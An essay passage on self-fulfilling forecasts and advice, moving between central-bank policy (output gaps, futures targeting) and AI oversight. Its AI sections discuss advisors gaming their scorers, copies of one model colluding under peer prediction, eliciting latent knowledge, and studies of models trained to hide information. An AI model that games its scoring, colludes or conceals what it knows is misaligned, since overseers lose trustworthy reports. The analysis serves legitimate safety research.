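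As well as direct rewards, this rules out saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one that forecasts best after release, because that version might have made events easier to predict. Developers may record what happened after release and use it to train a later version, but only as ordinary data. A company under commercial pressure could find these limits hard to follow, since it would naturally want to keep whichever model performs best in use.

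The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In its passage on performative prediction, the paper treats an announcement as an outside intervention, so the predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is this event if the system announces q?" Each such question has one correct answer given the data, even when several forecasts are self-consistent or none is. In the inflation example, the predictor would forecast 0.55 if the system announces 0.5 and 0.5875 if it announces 0.625, and would have no reason to favor either announcement.

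Separate software, which the paper calls a scaffold, then looks for a number to announce that the predictor would still give after taking the announcement into account. If there are several, it chooses by criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can announce the number that comes closest. Somebody still has to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 for the start-up, but that choice is now written down as a rule instead of hidden inside the AI. Heitzig offers the smallest-set rule as a candidate for this step.

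The designs for single forecasts give quite different answers in the two examples. The table assumes that the probability with no forecast is 0.5 for high inflation and 0.4 for the start-up.

| Design | High inflation | Start-up | Tests in the papers described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score with no safeguard | 0.625 | 0 or 1 | Calculations for random cases |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.5 | 0.4 | One small trained network |
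| Smallest self-consistent set | 0.5 to 0.571 | 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated values up to 0.40 | A numerical example |
| Scientist AI | 0.571 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, by a written rule | None |

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of consequence-invariance with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Announcing any probability of a step to the right between 0.25 and 0.75 makes that probability true. A predictor with a goal could steer the marker almost anywhere over many steps while remaining perfectly accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right symmetrically. If it announces 0.7 at position −3, it must announce 0.3 at position 3, so it cannot push the marker towards position 5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still push the marker towards zero, because that goal is symmetric.

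Their safety argument concerns predictors that turn out dangerous by accident. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if the harm would remain too likely even with the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they fit the training target and prove that

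chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows from simple algebra if C is finite, so the argument depends on R and C both being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm.

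That illustration assumes the mistakes are independent, but one false belief, such as that a certain tone always calms distressed people, could cause all 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the number is only meant to give a sense of scale. Without independence, however, there is no comparable estimate of R, and they say that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. They also measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It does not cover deliberate misuse either.

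The paper reports no experiments but proposes one. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by how well they fit the target, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

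## Are estimates of underlying drivers free of circularity, and can anyone check them?

Every design in the previous section tries to keep a forecast accurate despite the reaction it provokes. A driver estimate avoids this problem if it measures something the overseer's reaction cannot change. In the running example, where inflation is D − 0.5S, the driver D stays at 5 however strongly the bank reacts.

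An advisor also has less reason to exaggerate when it reports a true driver. An advisor scored on a forecast can gain by making the outcome more predictable, but overstating a cut in gas supply normally doesn't make the size of the cut easier to predict. If somebody eventually measures the cut, a proper scoring rule rewards an honest estimate. But many reported "drivers" depend partly on policy, and nobody ever measures some of the most important ones.

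### Causes that depend on policy

Woodford illustrated the first difficulty with a deliberately absurd proposal. Yields on Treasury bills (short-term government debt) have helped to forecast inflation, so a central bank might raise its interest rate whenever those yields are above average. But the yields partly reflect the bank's own rate, so raising the rate would also raise the yields, giving the bank a reason to raise the rate again.

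Commodity prices, which several Federal Reserve governors wanted to watch, are a less obvious case. One of them, Manuel Johnson, argued in 1988 that changes in monetary policy should affect commodity prices well before consumer prices. If he was right, commodity prices are a good early sign of the effects of policy, but they are not a pure driver, because policy influences them.

Expectations cause the most trouble, because they are a real cause of inflation and they depend on what people think the bank will do. Suppose energy costs and other outside pressures contribute 4 points to the driver, and expected inflation contributes half its own value:

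- If people expect inflation of 2, the driver is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The bank sets its rate at 6, and inflation is 2, as people expected.
- If people learn that the bank will leave its rate at 4, they expect inflation of 4. The driver is then 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and inflation is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4.

A reported driver of 5 is therefore correct only if people expect the bank to respond to it. The advisor can avoid this circularity by reporting only the 4 points of outside pressure, which are the same in both cases. The bank then has to estimate how expectations will respond, which adds another number that could be wrong. Reporting causes further back in the chain reduces the circularity but makes the report harder to use.

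An advisor can also change the driver by announcing it. If an AI tells the public that gas will be scarce, companies may hoard gas and make it scarcer. Suppose the driver is 4 + 0.2R, where R is the announced value. Without an announcement the driver is 4, but announcing 4 raises it to 4.8. Only an announcement of 5 is correct, so the advisor again has to find a self-consistent forecast. A central bank can avoid this by keeping the report private. A city council that wants to know the resale price of stolen phones should probably keep the report private too, because thieves could use the figure.

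### Using other people's estimates of the shocks

Bernanke and Woodford thought a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model, but they accepted that private forecasts may contain information the bank lacks. According to Woolsey, they suggested that the bank could feed the private sector's estimates of shocks to inflation and to the economy's productive capacity into its own model, then choose the policy that keeps private inflation forecasts on target.

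In the running example, suppose private forecasters think the driver is 6 when it is really 5. The bank puts 6 into its model and sets its rate at (6 − 2) / 0.5 = 8. The forecasters then expect inflation of 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, which is the bank's target. Their estimate of the driver doesn't change when the bank acts on it, so the bank's rate and the forecast don't keep changing in response to each other. But because the driver is really 5, inflation turns out to be 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Woolsey notes that Bernanke and Woodford were discussing this kind of case, in which the bank has the better estimate and would control inflation more accurately by using it.

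The method also assumes that forecasters agree with the bank about b, the strength of its control. If they think the driver is 6 and b is 0.75, they will expect zero inflation at a rate of 8. The bank would have to ask for their estimate of b as well, and would then rely on their structural model in addition to their data.

Bernanke and Woodford proposed instead that the bank testify publicly about the reasons for its policy and explain why its forecast differs from private ones. Woolsey prefers combining the bank's own forecast with private ones, but this reduces accuracy when the bank is right. In the example, the bank loses a full point of accuracy by adopting the private estimate completely, and half a point by splitting the difference. It would gain accuracy if the private estimate were correct, so the right compromise depends on each side's record at estimating drivers, which is hard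 to establish.

### The mark depends on the marker's model

When inflation is 3 and the rate is 4, the driver is 5 if b is 0.5 but 6 if b is 0.75. Two people whose values of b differ by 0.25 will disagree about the driver by 1 point at a rate of 4, by 1.5 points at a rate of 6, and not at all at a rate of zero. A driver is therefore hardest to check after the overseer has intervened strongly.

An advisor that wants a good score will adapt its reports to the model used to score them. Suppose the true driver is 5 and the bank wrongly believes that b is 0.75. The bank acts on whatever driver the advisor reports, then uses the same value of b to calculate what the driver must have been.

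| Reported driver | Rate the bank sets | Inflation | Driver the bank calculates afterwards | Squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 6.33 | 0.11 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 2 | 6.5 | 0 |

The honest report gets the worst mark in the table, while a false report of 6.5 gets a perfect mark and brings inflation exactly to target. The bank chooses the rate whose supposed effect, subtracted from the reported driver, leaves the target of 2. It later calculates the driver by adding the same supposed effect back to actual inflation. The difference between the reported and calculated drivers therefore always equals the amount by which inflation missed its target. So the bank is scoring whether the advisor got it to choose the right rate, although it thinks it is scoring a diagnosis.

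A bank that only wants to hit its target this year may be happy with that, but its records now contain a false value of 6.5 for the driver. If it later learned that b is 0.5 and acted on another report of 6.5, it would set its rate at 9 and push inflation down to 0.5.

The bank could instead mark the report under several models. Woodford recommended a similar practice for judging policies, following the economist Bennett McCallum, who simulated the same policy rule in several models of the economy. Woodford thought the exercise would show which disagreements between the models affect the answer, so that economists could look for evidence on those. Here, a report of 5 gets a penalty of 0 under a model in which b is 0.5 and a penalty of 1 under a model in which b is 0.75, so the bank would learn that it has to settle b before it can judge the advisor.

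### How accurate have driver estimates been?

Economists have the longest record with the output gap, the difference between an economy's actual output and its potential, or trend, output. A positive gap suggests that demand is pushing prices up. The gap is only partly a driver in the sense used here, because raising interest rates reduces output. The central bank is supposed to take only potential output as given, and nobody can observe it directly.

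In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) reconstructed the output gap estimates that eight standard methods would have given US policymakers in each quarter from 1965 to 1997, using only the data published at the time. They then compared these with estimates based on the data available in early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. The correlation between the original and final estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, depending on the method.

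The errors also lasted a long time. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, which implies that half of an error takes between about nine months and four years to fade. A bank that relied on such an estimate would make nearly the same mistake at several meetings in a row.

Official estimates of the output gap were no better. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates was 2.84 percentage points, while the gap had a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Under a common rule of thumb, a central bank moves its interest rate by half a point for each point of output gap, so an error of that size would have moved the rate by about 1.4 points.

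More accurate initial data would not solve most of this problem. To separate the sources of error, Orphanides and van Norden calculated what each method would have estimated for each quarter using final data only up to that quarter. Most of the error came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, before later data exist, rather than from corrections to published data. Methods that also used inflation data were no more reliable. Assuming that later revisions make the estimates more accurate, the size of those revisions is only a lower limit on the true error, because the final figures are estimates too.

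The 1970s show how this can go wrong. US productivity growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden judge that statisticians could not reasonably have built the slowdown into the trend before 1977. Suppose the trend fell from 4 percent a year to 3. A statistician who kept using 4 percent would overstate potential output by about 3 percent after three years, and a bank following the rule of thumb would set its rate 1.5 points too low. In other work, Orphanides found that the official gap estimates of the 1960s and 1970s needed even larger revisions than later estimates. He argued that the Fed's response to the gap was reasonable given what it believed, and that overestimates of potential output were an important cause of the decade's high inflation. Other economists put more blame on the Fed's willingness to tolerate inflation, but the two explanations are compatible.

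Orphanides and van Norden found in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* that many final estimates of the output gap appear to predict inflation quite well, but the estimates available when policymakers had to act did much worse.

The estimation method can reintroduce circularity even if the true driver is independent of policy. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2017) showed in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* that estimates of potential output for the United States and other countries gradually respond to demand changes that affect output only temporarily. Suppose a central bank sets its rate too high and output falls 4 percent below potential. If statisticians then lower their estimate of potential by 2 percent, the bank sees a gap of only 2 percent and corrects only half of its mistake.

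*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* partly defends such estimates by arguing that an inaccurate single figure can still be useful if it comes with a range that accurately reflects its uncertainty. An overseer can also discount the figure. If the original and final estimates vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.49, the bank should expect a reported gap of minus 4 percent to end up at about minus 2. With a correlation of 0.89, it should expect about minus 3.6. A bank that discounts its estimates this way will react less often to gaps that don't exist, but it will also respond too weakly to some real ones.

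### The neutral rate and the inflation of 2021–22

Central banks have similar trouble with the neutral interest rate, at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' estimates of where its policy rate will settle in the long run, which is close to the same thing. The median estimate fell from 4.25 percent in January 2012 to 2.5 percent in June 2019, then rose to 3 percent by December 2024, when individual estimates still differed by more than a percentage point. A bank that wants its policy rate to be one point above neutral has to start from an estimate of neutral, so any error in that estimate usually passes directly into the policy rate. Nobody ever observes the true neutral rate, so it is impossible to say for certain which policymaker was right.

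The Fed and its critics disagreed about both the type and the size of the driver behind the inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic. US consumer price inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. During 2021 the Fed had attributed much of the increase to temporary supply disruptions, and kept its rate near zero until March 2022. Critics such as Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, blamed excessive demand fueled by government stimulus. The distinction mattered because interest rates act slowly. If a supply disruption ends within months, a rate increase may have most of its effect after the disruption is over, whereas excess demand can persist until the central bank restrains it.

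Adam Shapiro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used categories of consumer spending to estimate how much of inflation came from supply and how much from demand. If a category's price and quantity both rise unexpectedly, demand has probably increased, and if the price rises but the quantity falls, supply has probably shrunk. In June 2022 he attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and about a third to demand, with the rest unclear.

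Later studies still disagreed about what caused the surge in inflation. Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge came from energy and food prices and shortages of particular goods, and that the tight labor market became more important over time. In 2024 Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri concluded that unexpectedly strong demand was the main cause. All four had the published inflation figures and far more hindsight than any central bank has when it sets its rate. They differed in how they inferred causes from the data, just as markers who assume different values of b calculate different drivers.

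### Can a contract measure the driver?

Jackson and Sumner (2006), in *Velocity Futures Markets*, proposed a way to get a checkable driver without a structural model. Traders would bet on next period's value of the goal variable divided by the current control setting. Statisticians publish both numbers, so anyone can calculate what each bet is worth.

Say the goal variable is total spending in the economy, or nominal GDP, and the control setting is the amount of money the central bank creates. The ratio of spending to money is the velocity of money, roughly the number of times a year each dollar is spent. If traders expect a ratio of 20 and the bank wants spending of $30 trillion, it should create $30 trillion / 20 = $1.5 trillion.

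The driver here is velocity, the ratio of spending to money, and the contract works very well if velocity does not depend on the amount of money. Spending would be $30 trillion with $1.5 trillion of money and $32 trillion with $1.6 trillion, but velocity would be 20 either way. Traders would not have to guess what the bank will do, and the bank could divide its spending target by velocity to find the right amount of money without knowing b.

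People may spend each dollar less often when there is more money. Suppose the ratio of spending to money is 32 − 8S, where S is the amount of money in trillions of dollars. Traders then have to guess what the bank will do. If they expect it to leave the amount at $1.25 trillion, they will expect a ratio of 22. The bank will then set the amount at 30 / 22 = $1.36 trillion, the ratio will be about 21.1, and spending will be about $28.8 trillion instead of $30 trillion.

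Traders who foresee the bank's response can do better. If they forecast a ratio of 20, the bank creates $1.5 trillion, the ratio turns out to be 20, and spending is on target. A forecast of 12 would also come true, with $2.5 trillion of money and the same level of spending. The circularity has returned, but it does less harm than in a market that forecasts the goal directly, because any correct ratio multiplied by the amount of money it leads the bank to create gives the target. The ratio also continues to vary with the outside causes, so it stays informative even if the bank hits its target every time.

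Jackson and Sumner argue that their contract weakens the case for a central bank having a structural model. That is fair for the bank, but in this example the traders need one, because they have to know how velocity responds to money to arrive at 20. In effect, they work out the amount of money that would hit the target and report it as a ratio.

The contract fails if extra money has no effect on spending, which can happen when interest rates are near zero and banks hold on to the money. Suppose spending stays at $27 trillion whatever the bank does. With $1.5 trillion of money, the ratio is 18, so the bank divides $30 trillion by 18 and raises the money supply to $1.67 trillion. The ratio then falls to 16.2, so the bank raises the money supply to $1.85 trillion, and so on without end. Sumner (2013) argues in *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* that a determined central bank can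 always raise spending eventually. He accepts that it might in principle have to buy the entire national debt and then riskier assets, but considers this very unlikely in the United States.

The ratio is also a poor guide for a bank that controls inflation through an interest rate. In the running example, inflation is 3 at a rate of 4, so the current ratio is 0.75. A bank that assumed this ratio was fixed would divide its target of 2 by 0.75 and cut its rate to 2.67, when it should raise the rate to 6.

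### Waiting for better data

Another option is to postpone the marking until the figures improve. Statisticians revise nominal GDP repeatedly, so Sumner recommends settling nominal GDP contracts on the third estimate, published about three months after the quarter ends, because it includes most of the data that arrive late. He would ignore later changes in definition. If statisticians began to count household work and GDP jumped by 15 percent, the bank should raise its target by 15 percent rather than force spending down to the old level.

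Three months is long enough to check an estimate of GDP but far too short for potential output, where most of the error comes from not knowing the later trend. An overseer could reward an estimate of this year's potential output for how close it comes to the figure that statisticians publish in, say, five years, which would give the advisor a reason to anticipate later data. But the overseer would have to choose the statisticians' method in advance, because different methods still give different answers after many years. The advisor would then do best by predicting that method's result, including any errors.

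Waiting for the final figure also doesn't remove the circularity that Coibion and colleagues describe. Suppose a bank keeps its rate too high for several years and the official estimate of potential output falls as a result. An advisor that expects the bank's error will lower its own estimate in advance, and the final figure will match it even though the economy's real capacity never changed.

### Paying advisors to agree

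Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, lets an overseer score advisors without anyone learning the true answer. The overseer asks several advisors about the same driver and scores each one on how well its answer predicts what another will report.

Suppose the driver is equally likely to be high or low, and each of two advisors has separate evidence that points the right way 80 percent of the time. An advisor whose evidence points to "high" should expect the other's to do the same with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The overseer treats a report of "high" as a 68 percent forecast that the other advisor will say "high", and a report of "low" as a 32 percent forecast. If the other advisor is honest, this advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.22 for reporting "high" and 0.35 for reporting "low". So each advisor does best by being honest,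 as long as the other is.

However, the advisors can do even better by colluding. If both always say "high", without looking at any evidence, each gives a 68 percent chance to something that is certain to happen, so its penalty is only 0.10. The overseer can prevent this by asking about many drivers and setting the reward to the rate of agreement on the same question minus the rate of agreement between answers to different questions. Honest advisors agree 68 percent of the time on the same question and 50 percent of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.18. Advisors who always say "high" agree every time in both cases, so they earn 0.

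More sophisticated collusion defeats this version too. Two advisors could say "high" whenever the question contains an even number of words. They would always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones. This would score 0.5, far more than honest answers do. Two copies of the same AI model might find a rule like this without communicating, because they share tendencies. They might also agree on a wrong answer by accident. Orphanides and van Norden found that estimates from their eight methods usually rose and fell together, even though they were often badly wrong. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when the advisors have separate evidence and different methods, and it does little to reveal an error they all share.

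### Getting an AI to report what it knows

An AI advisor might know the driver even if the overseer cannot check it. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but people who see only the picture would say the diamond is safe.

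People could try to train the AI by rewarding it for correct answers in cases they understand. But it would earn the same reward whether it learned to report what it believes or what a person looking at the camera would conclude. Those answers differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases the trainers would reward the wrong answer.

The central bank in the running example has this problem if it trains an AI on marks the bank gives it. The AI may have worked out that the driver is 5. But the bank wrongly believes that b is 0.75, so training would push the AI towards reporting 6.5.

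Scientist AI, the design by Bengio and colleagues that trains a predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers, addresses this by separating claims from facts. Before training, software would convert most ordinary text into records of who said what. The sentence "gas supply has fallen by a tenth" would become "this newspaper wrote, on this date, that gas supply has fallen by a tenth". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would enter the data as facts. For each claim, the system must also consider that someone may have made it because it is true.

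Suppose three newspapers report the fall in gas supply. The predictor starts with a 50 percent probability that the fall is real. Each newspaper would have a 90 percent chance of reporting it if it were real and a 20 percent chance if it were not. If the three reached their conclusions independently, the probability that the fall is real rises to 99 percent. If they all copied the same press release, their reports count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to 82 percent. An AI that merely imitated newspapers would repeat the claim in either case. An overseer can ask Scientist AI whether the claim is true, rather than what a newspaper would write.

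The approach assumes that the truth is often the simplest explanation for many separate claims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will have to be tested, especially in fields where the data contain few direct measurements. They specify what the conversion software must achieve, but not how to build it.

To address the problem of latent knowledge, Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor state its reasons in ordinary language. One part of the system proposes facts that might explain the data, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Those probabilities feed into the final answer, and training penalizes them if they are inconsistent. A false conclusion would therefore require false or inconsistent steps, which an auditor might find. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because the network could contain beliefs that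 it cannot express in words.

Even an honest predictor cannot report more than its evidence supports. If its only evidence is that inflation was 3 at a rate of 4, a driver of 5 with b at 0.5 fits exactly as well as a driver of 6 with b at 0.75. If it started with equal probabilities for the two, it should keep them equal. Those probabilities would be more useful to the bank than a confident estimate of 6.5, but the bank could not tell from them which rate to set.

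Researchers have begun to test whether they can extract hidden knowledge from language models. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave answers that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second AI tried to uncover the hidden information. In most of the settings, the best technique was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

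These results are encouraging for cases in which a model contains information that it could easily express in words. But the researchers could check the answers only because they had planted the secrets themselves. Nobody has a verified account of what caused the inflation of 2021–22, so a technique that passed both tests could still misdiagnose it without anyone being able to prove the error.

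## Does asking for the setting that would hit the target remove the circularity?

An overseer who gets a driver estimate still has to work out how to respond. The overseer can have the advisor do this too, by asking for the setting that would hit the target. In the running example, where an interest rate of S gives inflation of 5 − 0.5S and the target is 2, that setting is 6.

The advice "set the rate at 6" is a claim about what will happen at a rate of 6, so the bank tests the claim by following the advice. A forecast that assumes the bank will leave its rate at 4 no longer applies if the bank responds by changing the rate. With the advice, the advisor needs no theory of how the bank reacts to reports, and the bank has no reason to keep changing its rule.

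A recommended setting also stays informative about the driver when policy works well. If the driver rises from 5 to 6, the right rate rises from 6 to 8, however close the bank usually gets to its target. But a forecast barely moves with the driver when the bank reacts strongly to the forecast, so a small rounding error can distort policy. A rounding error of 0.1 in a recommended rate changes inflation by only 0.05 points.

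Sumner, who has made this argument for decades, writes that even Bernanke and Woodford, the best-known critics of forecast targeting, acknowledged that the method could work if traders predicted the instrument setting instead of the goal. Even if they did, they still thought that a central bank needs a structural model. The argument doesn't depend on their support, because it follows from what a recommended setting is. But it only covers an overseer who follows the advice exactly, and it assumes that one setting today is enough to determine the result.

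### An auction for the interest rate

In 1997 Sumner proposed getting a recommended setting from a market, a method he calls policy-instrument forecasting. Suppose the Federal Reserve wants nominal GDP (total spending) to grow by 3.65 percent over the next year. It offers to buy or sell contracts at a fixed $1.0365 each. Each contract will pay, in dollars, next year's nominal GDP divided by this year's. If spending grows by 5 percent, a contract pays $1.05 and its buyer gains 1.35 cents. If spending grows by 2 percent, the seller gains 1.65 cents. So people who expect growth above 3.65 percent want to buy, and people who expect less want to sell.

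The Fed collects a separate set of orders for each interest rate it might choose:

| Interest rate | What most traders expect at that rate | Orders | What the Fed does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | Growth above 3.65% | More buyers than sellers | Cancels them |
| 2.25% | No majority either way | Roughly balanced | Carries them out |
| 2.50% | Growth below 3.65% | More sellers than buyers | Cancels them |

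The Fed then sets its rate at 2.25 percent. A trader who places an order for that rate only has to judge how fast spending would grow at 2.25 percent, not what the Fed will do. The Fed doesn't need to know how strongly its rate affects spending. It also takes almost no financial risk, because the buyers' gains roughly equal the sellers' losses.

The balance of orders depends on how much money is on each side, not directly on how far traders expect growth to miss the target. Suppose that at a rate of 2.25 percent, traders with $60 million expect growth of 3.5 percent and traders with $40 million expect 5 percent. Their average forecast, weighted by money, is 4.1 percent, which is above the target. But if they all bet everything they have, sellers outweigh buyers and the Fed picks a lower rate, which raises growth further. Traders who expect a large miss have reason to bet more, so the error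 may be smaller in practice. An order also counts only if other people's orders make its rate the winner, so the distortions at issue in the futarchy dispute can arise here too.

### When the overseer goes only halfway

Suppose the central bank in the running example has its rate at 4 and always moves it halfway towards the advisor's recommendation. A rate of 6 would hit the inflation target, but if the advisor recommends 6, the bank sets 5 and inflation is 2.5. An advisor judged on whether inflation hits the target must therefore recommend 8, so that the bank sets 6. If the bank moved only a quarter of the way, the advisor would have to recommend 12. The recommendation, like a forecast, depends on how the bank reacts to it.

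This is harmless as long as both sides know the fraction and it never changes. But a new governor who trusted the advisor and adopted the full 8 would push inflation down to 1. And if the bank concluded from the high numbers that its advisor exaggerates, and began to discount its recommendations more, the advisor would recommend even higher numbers.

A limit on the size of each step is worse. If the bank never moves the rate by more than one point at a time, every recommendation of 5 or more leads to a rate of 5, and an advisor judged on the result has no reason to prefer 6 to 60. The bank can avoid both problems by asking which rate would bring inflation to 2 if the bank set exactly that rate, and by not blaming the advisor for results at other rates. Sumner's auction already includes this condition, because each order is for a stated rate.

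### When the setting is itself news

A rate increase may lead people to think that the central bank has seen bad news about inflation. They have some reason to, since the Fed's own inflation forecasts have historically been better than private ones. Suppose each point that the bank adds to its rate above 4 makes people expect more inflation and so adds 0.1 points to the driver. Inflation is then

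5 + 0.1(S − 4) − 0.5S = 4.6 − 0.4S

and the right rate is 6.5 instead of 6. That recommendation is still correct after the bank adopts it. The news has only made the control weaker, which an advisor who knows about the effect can allow for. If each point added 0.5 to the driver, however, the two effects would cancel out. Inflation would be 3 at every rate, and no recommended setting would exist.

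Publishing the advice complicates this, because people can react to a recommendation that the bank hasn't followed. If they treat a recommended 6.5 as bad news and the bank stays at 4, inflation will be 3.25 instead of 3, so publishing the advice would have made the problem slightly worse.

### When the effects arrive late

Interest rates take a year or more to affect inflation, so the result depends on several decisions. Suppose inflation two years from now will be

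5 − 0.25 × (this year's rate) − 0.25 × (next year's rate).

This year's rate and next year's have to add up to 12, so the bank should set 6 now if it will set 6 next year, but 8 now if it will go back to 4. An advisor can't recommend a rate for this year without predicting what the bank will do next year, when it may well ask for advice again.

The worst case is a bank that everyone trusts to correct its mistakes. If it sets its rate at 4 now, it will set 8 next year, and if it sets 8 now, it will set 4 next year. Inflation comes out at 2 either way, so every rate is "the setting that hits the target". In Sumner's auction, traders who believed this would expect growth of 3.65 percent at each of the settings 2.00, 2.25 and 2.50 percent, and their orders would not favor any of them. Bernanke and Woodford found the same problem with forecasts, which don't show how to make policy succeed if traders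 already expect it to.

The advisor could recommend a whole path for the rate, such as 6 this year and 6 next year. That answer is definite, and it stays right if the bank keeps to the path. But drivers change, and a bank that refused to revise next year's rate would be ignoring news to keep old advice valid. Asking for the setting works best when the control takes effect quickly relative to the time between the overseer's decisions.

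### Letting traders move the money

In Sumner's better-known proposal, index futures targeting, trades change policy directly instead of producing a recommendation. The Fed again offers to buy and sell contracts at $1.0365. When someone sells $1 of contracts because they expect too little spending, the Fed automatically buys $1,000 of government bonds with newly created money. When someone buys $1 of contracts, it sells $1,000 of bonds and takes money out of circulation. Trading continues until the money supply reaches a level at which traders, taken together, expect spending to be on target.

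The Fed would hold the contract's price fixed, which confuses people who expect to learn something from the price. The economist Noah Smith suggested that the scheme would be subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when somebody uses it as a target. Sumner replied in *Noah Smith criticizes NGDP futures targeting* that the market would be the Fed's rate-setting committee, not something the Fed consults. He asks readers to imagine the committee growing from 12 members to 13, and eventually to 100 million, with pay that depends on being right.

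A proposal by Robert Hall also relies on self-interest. The Fed would pay banks interest on their reserves, the money they keep at the Fed. The rate would be the Treasury bill yield plus the amount by which growth exceeds the target. If the yield is 4.5 percent and growth is 1 percentage point too high, reserves would earn 5.5 percent. Banks that expect this would hold more reserves and spend less on other assets, which would slow growth.

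All these schemes avoid the simplest form of circularity, in which the Fed watches a price that already reflects its reaction. Woolsey, who supports the general idea, found a related problem in the version based on trades (*Index Futures and the Circularity Problem*, 2010). In Woolsey's example, everybody knows that total spending will be 1 percent below target unless the Fed creates exactly $100 billion. Selling contracts looks profitable. But a sale would make the Fed create the money, which would put spending on target and leave the seller with no gain. So nobody sells, the Fed doesn't create the money, and spending misses the target by an amount everybody knew in advance.

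There are several ways out:

- The Fed can act first. In Sumner, in *NGDP futures*, the Fed sets the amount of money at its own best estimate before trading opens, so that traders only correct its errors. Woolsey notes that the problem survives if the Fed thinks $90 billion is enough, everybody else knows that the figure is $100 billion, and they all know that the others know.
- One public-spirited person can sell contracts anyway, and lose only the cost of trading.
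- Traders can disagree. People who think the economy needs more than $100 billion sell, people who think it needs less buy, and each side expects to profit from the other.

Woolsey relies mainly on disagreement and thinks the puzzle arises from treating the market as one person. This answer is good for an economy whose forecasters disagree, but it would be poor for an overseer who replaced the traders with many copies of one AI model, since the copies might agree about nearly everything.

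Trading costs leave a smaller error that disagreement may not remove. *Should Central Banks Target CPI Futures?* (Cowen 1997) gives an example in which a price index has a target of 100, traders expect 98 and each contract costs a dollar to trade. They stop selling once they expect 99, because the last dollar of profit would only cover their costs. The index ends up below target, and the central bank in effect pays for the trading. *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem* (Woolsey 2013) uses the same reasoning to explain why Sumner began to suggest subsidies.

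Sumner thinks the remaining error would be small. Traders would deposit about 10 percent of a contract's value, so a trader who correctly predicted that spending would fall 2 percent below target would earn 20 percent on the deposit. A market that allowed misses of 2 percent would be a failure by the standards of finance, but a great improvement on 2008–09, when US spending fell about 9 percent below trend. The Fed could attract more traders with a small subsidy. In his example, $100,000 spread over 50,000 contracts adds $2 to the return on each $100 deposit.

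He compares the system to a guardrail on a mountain road, which is useful even if no car ever touches it. The comparison suits a central bank that mostly knows what to do and needs protection against rare, large errors. It is less suitable for an overseer who wants to be told the right setting, because a guardrail doesn't steer.

The interest-rate auction has a version of the same problem. If everyone agreed that 2.25 percent was exactly right, nobody would expect to profit from an order at that rate, and the Fed would cancel the profitable-looking orders at every other rate. Traders would then have no reason to submit orders, even though a full set would reveal the right rate.

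### Who gets the last move?

Garrison and White objected in *Can Monetary Stabilization Policy Be Improved by CPI Futures Targeting?* (1997) that people would have no incentive to bet until it was too late to adjust the amount of money. A trader who waits learns more about the economy and what the Fed is doing, and loses nothing if the contract's price is fixed.

In Cowen's example, a contract expires at the end of September and pays according to prices in late August, and monetary policy takes six months to affect prices. After March 1, the central bank can no longer change the result. Traders can still watch the economy, and if they see that prices will come in low, they will sell as many contracts as they can at the fixed price. The bank has promised to buy them all, so one visible mistake could bankrupt it or force it to abandon the system.

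The bank could stop trading on February 1 and keep adjusting policy for the last month. But then it could mislead traders into betting one way, move policy the other way during February and collect the winnings. Even if the bank were honest, bets made in January would mostly reflect traders' guesses about its decisions in February. Cowen concludes that this brings back the circularity the scheme was meant to remove. Stopping trading and policy changes at the same moment doesn't work either, because nobody knows exactly how long policy takes to have an effect.

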